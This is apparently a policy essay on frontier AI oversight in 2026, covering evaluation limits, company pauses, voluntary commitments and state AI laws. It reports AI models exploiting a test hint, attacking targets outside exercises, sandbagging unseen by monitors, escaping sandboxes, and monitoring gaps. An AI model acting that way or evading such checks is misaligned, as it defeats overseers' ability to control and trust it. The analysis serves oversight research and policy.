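A test becomes saturated when models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one. This has been a concern in all three areas OpenAI tracks. The company retired both tests it had used for the High level in cybersecurity. In biology, Astra exceeded the chosen threshold on three of four tests for the High level, but two of those tests may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering dropping them too. It also replaced older tests of AI research ability, partly because models had begun to reach the maximum score.

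New tests can have faults that are hard to spot. In one biology test, models had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell them that only one was correct, but some early versions of Astra worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI noticed this by reading the models' transcripts, and it retired the test.

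Even a sound test sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that better prompts, more time or further training could bring out abilities that its testers missed. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Testers look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI had Astra attempt tasks that its staff had given to other models. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

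The rate was much higher when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 50.6% of samples. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence in either direction, partly because of that awareness and because Apollo had only three days to do the work.

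OpenAI checked whether Astra's good results were due to awareness of being tested. In the redone tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned a test, Astra had 57% fewer. This suggests that the awareness Astra expressed doesn't explain its results, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that Astra didn't express.

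Test awareness can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. The institute could not tell how much of this behaviour occurred because Astra suspected it was in a simulation. The result would be less worrying if Astra would attack only when it correctly recognised a simulation. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking actions outside their limits.

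The chain of thought is becoming less reliable as evidence. Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol on reasoning of similar length. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests, Astra did so without alerting even monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI's framework addresses deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, by requiring either a test method that overcomes it or a cautious estimate of the model's true ability, but that estimate is hard to make if nobody can tell that the model sandbagged. These failures occurred mostly when OpenAI asked for them, and the company found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

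### Thresholds that leave room for judgement

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number. The company's experts had shown success against a browser and an operating system, while Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, somewhat to its own disadvantage, but the wording would have let a less cautious company conclude that the same results fell short of the threshold.

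Scoring rules can matter as much as wording. On a biology test with a pass mark of 80%, Astra scored 63% after refusing many of the questions. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, in case Astra could have answered them correctly, and the score rose to 90%. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI set several provisional marks through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing them was difficult. Astra fell short of every mark.

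The required response also leaves room for interpretation, and OpenAI itself decided when the requirement applied and when it had been met. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August it stopped the work on Astra that failed its new security requirements, but it continued other training and testing. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not resume the stopped work until it met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards and therefore did not have to halt development completely. It also did not declare that the Critical threshold had been met until 1 September, after most of these steps.

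OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models reach levels that it first described in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. New thresholds may be better informed, but they may also be more convenient for the company, which will write them knowing how its current models score.

### Models in use before release

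Many frameworks were first written out of concern that customers would misuse released models, but models can also cause harm during training, testing and internal deployment. OpenAI's framework requires protection against misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that neither users nor developers want, when a model with High cyber capability is used internally on a large scale. This requirement may not cover a test run.

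The Hugging Face breach began in such a test. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its main training runs and on staff use of its most advanced models. It did not monitor every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. After checking, the company believed that the safeguards on its public products, which were tighter than those on its test agents, would have prevented the breach.

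OpenAI now monitors all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If its staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model must also pass an alignment check before staff can use it. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, which gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to monitor less.

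In November OpenAI described a wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Staff can stop research models' output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same article reports that on 20 September, after many of the new controls were in place, a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

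### How late danger signs surfaced in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long it can take for a warning to reach anyone outside the company:

| Event | When it happened | When the company discovered it | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, in a report to the Australian government |
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
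| Breaches of three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's incident | May | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed it |

The report to the Australian government came 84 days after the Medicare access. Anthropic announced its breaches at least three months after the earliest one, and Anadolu Agency covered the announcement in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google took about four months to confirm its incident.

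The Hugging Face case moved fastest, but Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring did not catch this large operation by its own models while it was happening. Anthropic announced its breaches after OpenAI had disclosed this one, so the publicity may have led Anthropic to examine its own tests more closely.

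These dates don't always show whether a company discovered an incident late or discovered it promptly and took months to tell anyone. Better monitoring would help only in the first case, and a duty to report would help in the second. Four cases are also too few to establish a typical delay. They leave out any incident that nobody has noticed or disclosed, so the average in the table may well be too short.

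There is some evidence of improvement. OpenAI had publicly reported the 20 September incident by the 25th (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), but by then the company was watching for this kind of failure.

### The companies' case

Companies argue that only they can do this work, because they can test a model months before outsiders see it and they know how they trained it. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks from its staff's work and found 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. No outside group has a comparable record of real use. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a powerful AI chip.

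Outside testers had much less access and time. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of an older model instead. The UK institute ran out of time to test how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks.

Companies have also volunteered information that made them look bad. OpenAI disclosed its suspicion about Astra within a day, before it finished testing. It later admitted the gaps in its earlier monitoring and reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic announced its own breaches. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had reason to keep all of this quiet.

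But part of the companies' advantage comes from their own decisions about access. OpenAI, for example, gave Apollo three days. Embedded evaluators would have more time and see more, whether companies invite them or a law requires them. Even with limited access, the UK institute found behavior that OpenAI's tests had not shown. OpenAI had placed tempting targets beside very difficult cyber tasks, and Astra never attacked those targets. In the institute's simulation, which included an apparently accidental internet connection, Astra attacked outside targets in about one run in eight. OpenAI published both results.

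## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Once a company finds a danger in its model, it has to decide whether to do what it promised. That may mean holding back a product or stopping a training run while rivals carry on, and nobody can force it to do so until a government intervenes. The evidence on what companies do comes mainly from a large study of the promises they made in 2023 and a handful of cases in 2026 in which OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed important work.

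### The White House commitments

Seven companies accepted the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight commitments, including to try to break their own models before release, to share information about dangers with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

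In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the eight commitments. The three indicators for model weights, for example, are whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what it promised.

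Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the indicators left considerable room for interpretation. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to fulfil a promise of "advancing privacy".

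The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The top six all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. The overall average understates the record of the frontier companies because it includes firms such as Adobe and Salesforce. The researchers argue that some of the promises didn't suit companies that mostly don't develop models.

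The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. These results matter for watchful waiting because a government cannot respond to a danger it has not heard about, and an order to stop a model achieves little once someone has stolen a copy.

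Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them don't make models that generate either and got their points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps promote the models.

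A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise without publishing anything, and it may have had good security reasons to say little about model weights. A point shows that a company described a practice, but not that the practice worked. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already suited the commitments better.

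### Later promises

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made further pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centered on writing safety frameworks. The companies did fairly well at producing these frameworks, which is easy to check. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter article written at the Paris summit in February 2025, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out whether a company follows its framework when doing so costs money.

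*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed similar safety commitments in December 2024. They pledged to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A revised version in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in high-risk fields and attracted five new signatories. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. American companies therefore have little evidence of whether their Chinese competitors are being careful.

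Companies can also withdraw a promise. In 2018, after employee protests, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford grants that the change may have been justified and that such flexibility is one attraction of voluntary commitments. But he sees a pattern of companies making bold promises while the public is paying attention and quietly retreating when the market changes. He argues that reputational pressure can make companies keep their promises only if governments and the public continue to watch them.

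### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company's promise to stop is the most important one for watchful waiting. In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The promise did not depend on what other companies did, so Anthropic could not cite a rival's progress as a reason to continue.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that a careful developer who stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead, which may leave the world no safer. This argument holds if the rivals are less careful and the pause is long enough for them to overtake. A company several months ahead could pause briefly without losing its lead,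 which is presumably why the new policy still allows for a pause when Anthropic has a large lead.

That condition may seldom apply. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei himself says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a close race, a company can nearly always say that it lacks a significant lead, and it is also most tempted to neglect safety. The new policy therefore exempts close races, where the old promise would have been most useful.

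Anthropic has since described other conditions under which it would slow down or stop. In June 2026 it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The blogger called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." In November, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

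This last promise depends on the company's leaders changing their minds, rather than on what competitors do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out if he were wrong. The 2023 policy at least tied a pause to a comparison between test results and safeguards. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Fear of losing the lead explains why Anthropic would not stop alone, but it is not a reason to oppose a joint pause. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be made safe, would still apply to a joint pause.

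### Exceptions for a rival's behaviour

OpenAI's framework also has a section on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what already exists. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

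This exception is narrower than Anthropic's in some respects. It depends on something a rival has done, which outsiders may be able to observe, whereas Anthropic's depends on an estimate of its own lead. It also sets a minimum, but one that falls with the standards of the least careful developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, being more careful requires very little.

The reasoning behind such exceptions works better for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by refusing them. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds a danger of its own, whatever other companies have released. Suppose each such model has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. A second model then raises the total chance from 1% to 1.99%, so a company that relaxed its precautions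 against loss of control because a rival had none would nearly double the danger.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Promises to stop became weaker in 2026, but companies stopped more often. The table lists the main cases.

| Step | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face breach and signs of Critical cyber ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products |
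| Anthropic's summer halt | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model's access to the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Tests of containment by teams of AI agents |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's failure to meet safety standards in time | Public release | Open-ended; OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November | Use of models already released |
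| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No specific incident | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Product releases |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | Completion of any model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to make future models more capable | 14 days each time | Alignment, security and safety research |

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face breach was broader than the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting to meet the new security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI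 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so that work was delayed less than research on making the models stronger.

The reason for the pause is not entirely clear. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. Both statements could be true, since the company was also worried about Astra. But an outsider can't tell from them whether a similar breach by a less capable model would lead to another pause.

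OpenAI says the work was very costly and delayed its frontier research. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the larger, unknown cost of the delays and the cost of the new monitoring, which OpenAI has to pay for as long as it keeps the system running.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says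 it repaired the weaknesses before it restarted training, and that its agents found no easy route to the internet that would have let them hide from its monitors.

These findings are good evidence that the pause was useful. Although OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its defences, 11 days of concentrated testing still exposed serious gaps. The findings also suggest that its models had been training for several weeks behind weaker barriers than the company believed.

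While training was stopped, OpenAI published guidelines that could make such checks routine. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use to show that a risk is acceptable. But OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Training resumed three days later, while the company was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

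GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI gave up a planned release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had intended to release the model in October but shelved it after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Customers could still use the earlier Astra, which reduced the commercial loss, but OpenAI left a finished or nearly finished product unsold.

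### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic was due to start pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining would begin in January at the earliest, and later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights against theft and improve alignment. Of the longer stops, only this one did not follow an incident or a worrying test result, so it is the closest to what supporters of voluntary restraint hope for.

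According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The prospectus listed the delay as a business risk. The blogger finds it suspicious that the company later presented the same delay as leadership on safety, but he believes that Anthropic really did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

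Meanwhile the company kept selling new products, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delayed model would not have earned any money for months, so delaying it is easier to accept than losing a current product.

An earlier decision may have set Anthropic back more. In October, again according to the Tech Trenches post, Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold began in the same month that Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. If Amodei's account is right, the company made its largest known sacrifice just after dropping that promise. However, he has more reason than anyone to make the lost lead look large, and he published his estimate months after the event.

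The 14-day rule addresses a newer worry, that each model will speed up the creation of the next. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety research. The two kinds of research often overlap. Using the model to find out why training fails, for example, may improve both safety and capability, and Anthropic decides how to classify such work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants the law to impose a much longer wait on every frontier company.

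### Stopping while rivals continue

In 2026, OpenAI stopped training its best models twice in three months, and Anthropic postponed a major training run without waiting for anyone else. These cases disprove the simplest criticism of voluntary restraint, that no company will ever stop while its competitors carry on. Both companies held back despite being in a situation that Wildeford compares to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off being careful but each gains by cutting corners.

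But the stops were short compared with the leads that companies were trying to protect. WPXI reported that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. It could be half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only if that rival didn't slow down, and OpenAI had been holding back its own models. None of the cases shows what a company would do if it needed a year to make a model safe and a competitor was about to overtake it.

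Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Funds that follow MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock by the end of that day, and the prospectus had disclosed the delay weeks before. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss. They might react differently to an open-ended halt.

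The delays also don't show that development has slowed overall. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The estimate came a few weeks before Amodei announced the delay, so it does not measure the delay's effect. But a company improving its models twice as fast can lose six weeks every year and still make far more progress than before.

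The companies' written promises explain little of what happened. Anthropic held back one model and postponed another after it had weakened its pledge. OpenAI's framework called for action when Astra approached the Critical level, but the September pause followed a security failure that had little to do with any capability threshold. Most of the stops came soon after an embarrassing incident, when the companies had urgent technical repairs to make and the public was watching. A government can therefore expect some restraint after a visible failure, but it has much less reason to expect restraint when the only warning is an ambiguous test result that nobody outside the company has seen.

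### Checking a pause from outside

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, so OpenAI could not have pretended to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but they cannot see a training run. OpenAI said that its summer pause lasted two weeks but gave no start date in either of its two main accounts. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for its next model. Outsiders also will not see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start.

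METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations invited by OpenAI, found several weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One weakness could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times. The public therefore still had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fixes had worked.

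Embedded evaluators could in principle verify companies' other promises, for example by confirming when a training run stopped and what work continued meanwhile. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit them. Mowshowitz praises the promise but reports in thezvi that the companies have not fully kept it, because they want to protect their trade secrets and find full access expensive and annoying to provide.

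Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report what they have done about each promise within a set period, such as six months. To apply this to a pause, a company would name the training run, its planned start date and the safeguards required before it can begin, and give these details to an independent evaluator before the pause starts. Anthropic could do this for its January run without revealing them to competitors.

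## How voluntary commitments become law

A company can rewrite its own promises, so watchful waiting needs some way of turning them into law. One theory is that companies try out tests and safety frameworks, everyone learns which ones work, and lawmakers copy those. A rival theory is that voluntary practice reduces the pressure for a law, and that if a law comes anyway, the companies have already written its terms. Soon after the White House commitments of July 2023, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that they could not yet tell whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation. Three years of legislation now give a partial answer. California, New York and Illinois made companies write down and publish their safety practices, as many had already promised to do, but none of the three made a company hold back a dangerous model.

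### Evidence from other industries

Amodei calls his version of the prototype theory the "race to the top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This can spread good habits among firms that compete for the same staff, but only a law would bind a company that doesn't mind losing such recruits.

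The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled the rival theory outside AI in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people do it only if they expect to gain enough. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign would cost 30. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth a little over 70, the law would add less than the campaign would cost, so no law passes. The public does about as well as if it had campaigned and won, but it depends on the companies to keep the improvements in place. If the campaign would instead cost 60, the companies need to offer only a little over 40. Maxwell and his colleagues also found that American firms cut their toxic releases more where the threat of regulation was greater, which they measured by membership of conservation groups.

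The best-known case in which the effects of self-regulation were measured is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry adopted in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic releases of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996 and found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

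Chemical plants differ from AI laboratories, and one programme can't show that all self-regulation fails. But King and Lenox could measure the failure only because a federal law already required plants to report their toxic releases. Outsiders have no comparable record for AI companies. That is a reason for transparency laws, even if one doubts that disclosure alone makes anyone safer.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

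The White House commitments applied to future models more powerful than any that existed in July 2023. The companies promised adversarial testing of these models by insiders and outsiders, with cybersecurity and biological risks as priorities. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the text did not specify how the results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger and release the model without breaking this promise.

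The Seoul commitments of May 2024 filled that gap. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk in its safety framework and to hold back any model that exceeded them. Twenty leading companies signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2024, the voluntary prototype therefore included a duty to explain and a duty to stop.

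### What became law

The table compares the two sets of promises with the main laws that followed. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it explains how a company can meet the broadly worded duties in the AI Act.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No, only testing | Promised | Required of companies that sign the Code | Required | Required | Required |
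| Incident reports | No deadline | No deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Outside audit | Outside testing promised | Optional | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Required |
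| Minimum safety standard | None | Each company sets its own | A general duty to assess and reduce risk | None | None | None |
| Power to block release | None | The company promises to hold back a model it judges too risky | Yes, for the European Commission | None | None | None |

The American laws closely follow the Seoul promises in the top row but leave out those in the bottom row. The same companies had promised both to publish a framework and to hold back a dangerous model, so established practice alone doesn't explain why lawmakers adopted the first promise more readily than the second. Outside testing was also common practice, yet only Illinois required it. The companies resisted laws that would have taken decisions away from them, but accepted having to describe the decisions they made.

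The EU is a partial exception. Its legislators passed the binding law first and left the details to a voluntary code, and the European Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market. But outside evaluation was disputed there too. Companies complained that requiring it went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio, who led the working group on risk reduction, said they should not "grade their own homework". The final Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

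### The duties that lawmakers dropped

Later bills and drafts left out two requirements that California legislators had proposed. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required companies to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement known as a "kill switch." CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. California legislators also added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote.

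New York's RAISE Act lost more of its original provisions. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, but the final law has no such ban. CSIS reports that the final law also dropped an audit requirement and whistleblower protections. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the original text. Much of the replacement came from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

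New York did keep some differences. Pozza, Scott and White point to two of them in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. That office could make the law stricter without another vote in the legislature, but it will have little to do before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

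CSIS attributes the missing duties to industry opposition and a worry that they were too prescriptive. It also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because once California passed a mild law, other states moved quickly towards the same text. Governor Gavin Newsom encouraged this by calling SB 53 a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. Lock-in helps disclosure spread, but it also makes the first compromise hard to improve.

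Some of the cuts have a more innocent explanation than industry pressure. A legislature can easily check whether a company has published a document, but "unreasonable risk" is hard to define when nobody agrees on how to measure it. The New York ban would also have depended on the company's own judgement that its model was too risky, so a company could have avoided the ban by judging the risk acceptable. Industry pressure and immature science both pushed lawmakers towards disclosure, and the drafting history can't show how much each contributed.

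### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), openly follows the prototype theory. The legislature found that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. A large frontier developer is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law prescribes no particular safety standard, as an analysis by the California State Assembly notes.

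SB 53 is stronger than the table shows in one respect, because a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. If the framework says "we will stop if the model can do X", that promise is legally binding. But the company can remove the promise without any official's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Companies can also choose which of their documents become legally binding. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its best-known safety policy is separate from its legal obligations. A rational company will make fewer and vaguer promises in a document it can be fined for violating. In general, making voluntary commitments enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less.

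Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power just to investigate the Hugging Face breach. A fine of this size would embarrass a frontier company more than hurt it financially.

The duty to report incidents also has gaps. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

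- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

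The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries and apparently nothing near $1 billion in damage, so it would count under SB 53 only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the last item describes. The most alarming AI incident of the summer may therefore have fallen outside the law California wrote to track such dangers. Near misses are more useful warnings than accidents because governments still have time to act on them, but SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm.

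SB 53 gives officials some information that companies had not routinely published. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, every three months by default. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger. The incident reports and the summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public will see only anonymised annual figures.

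### The FRONTIER Act

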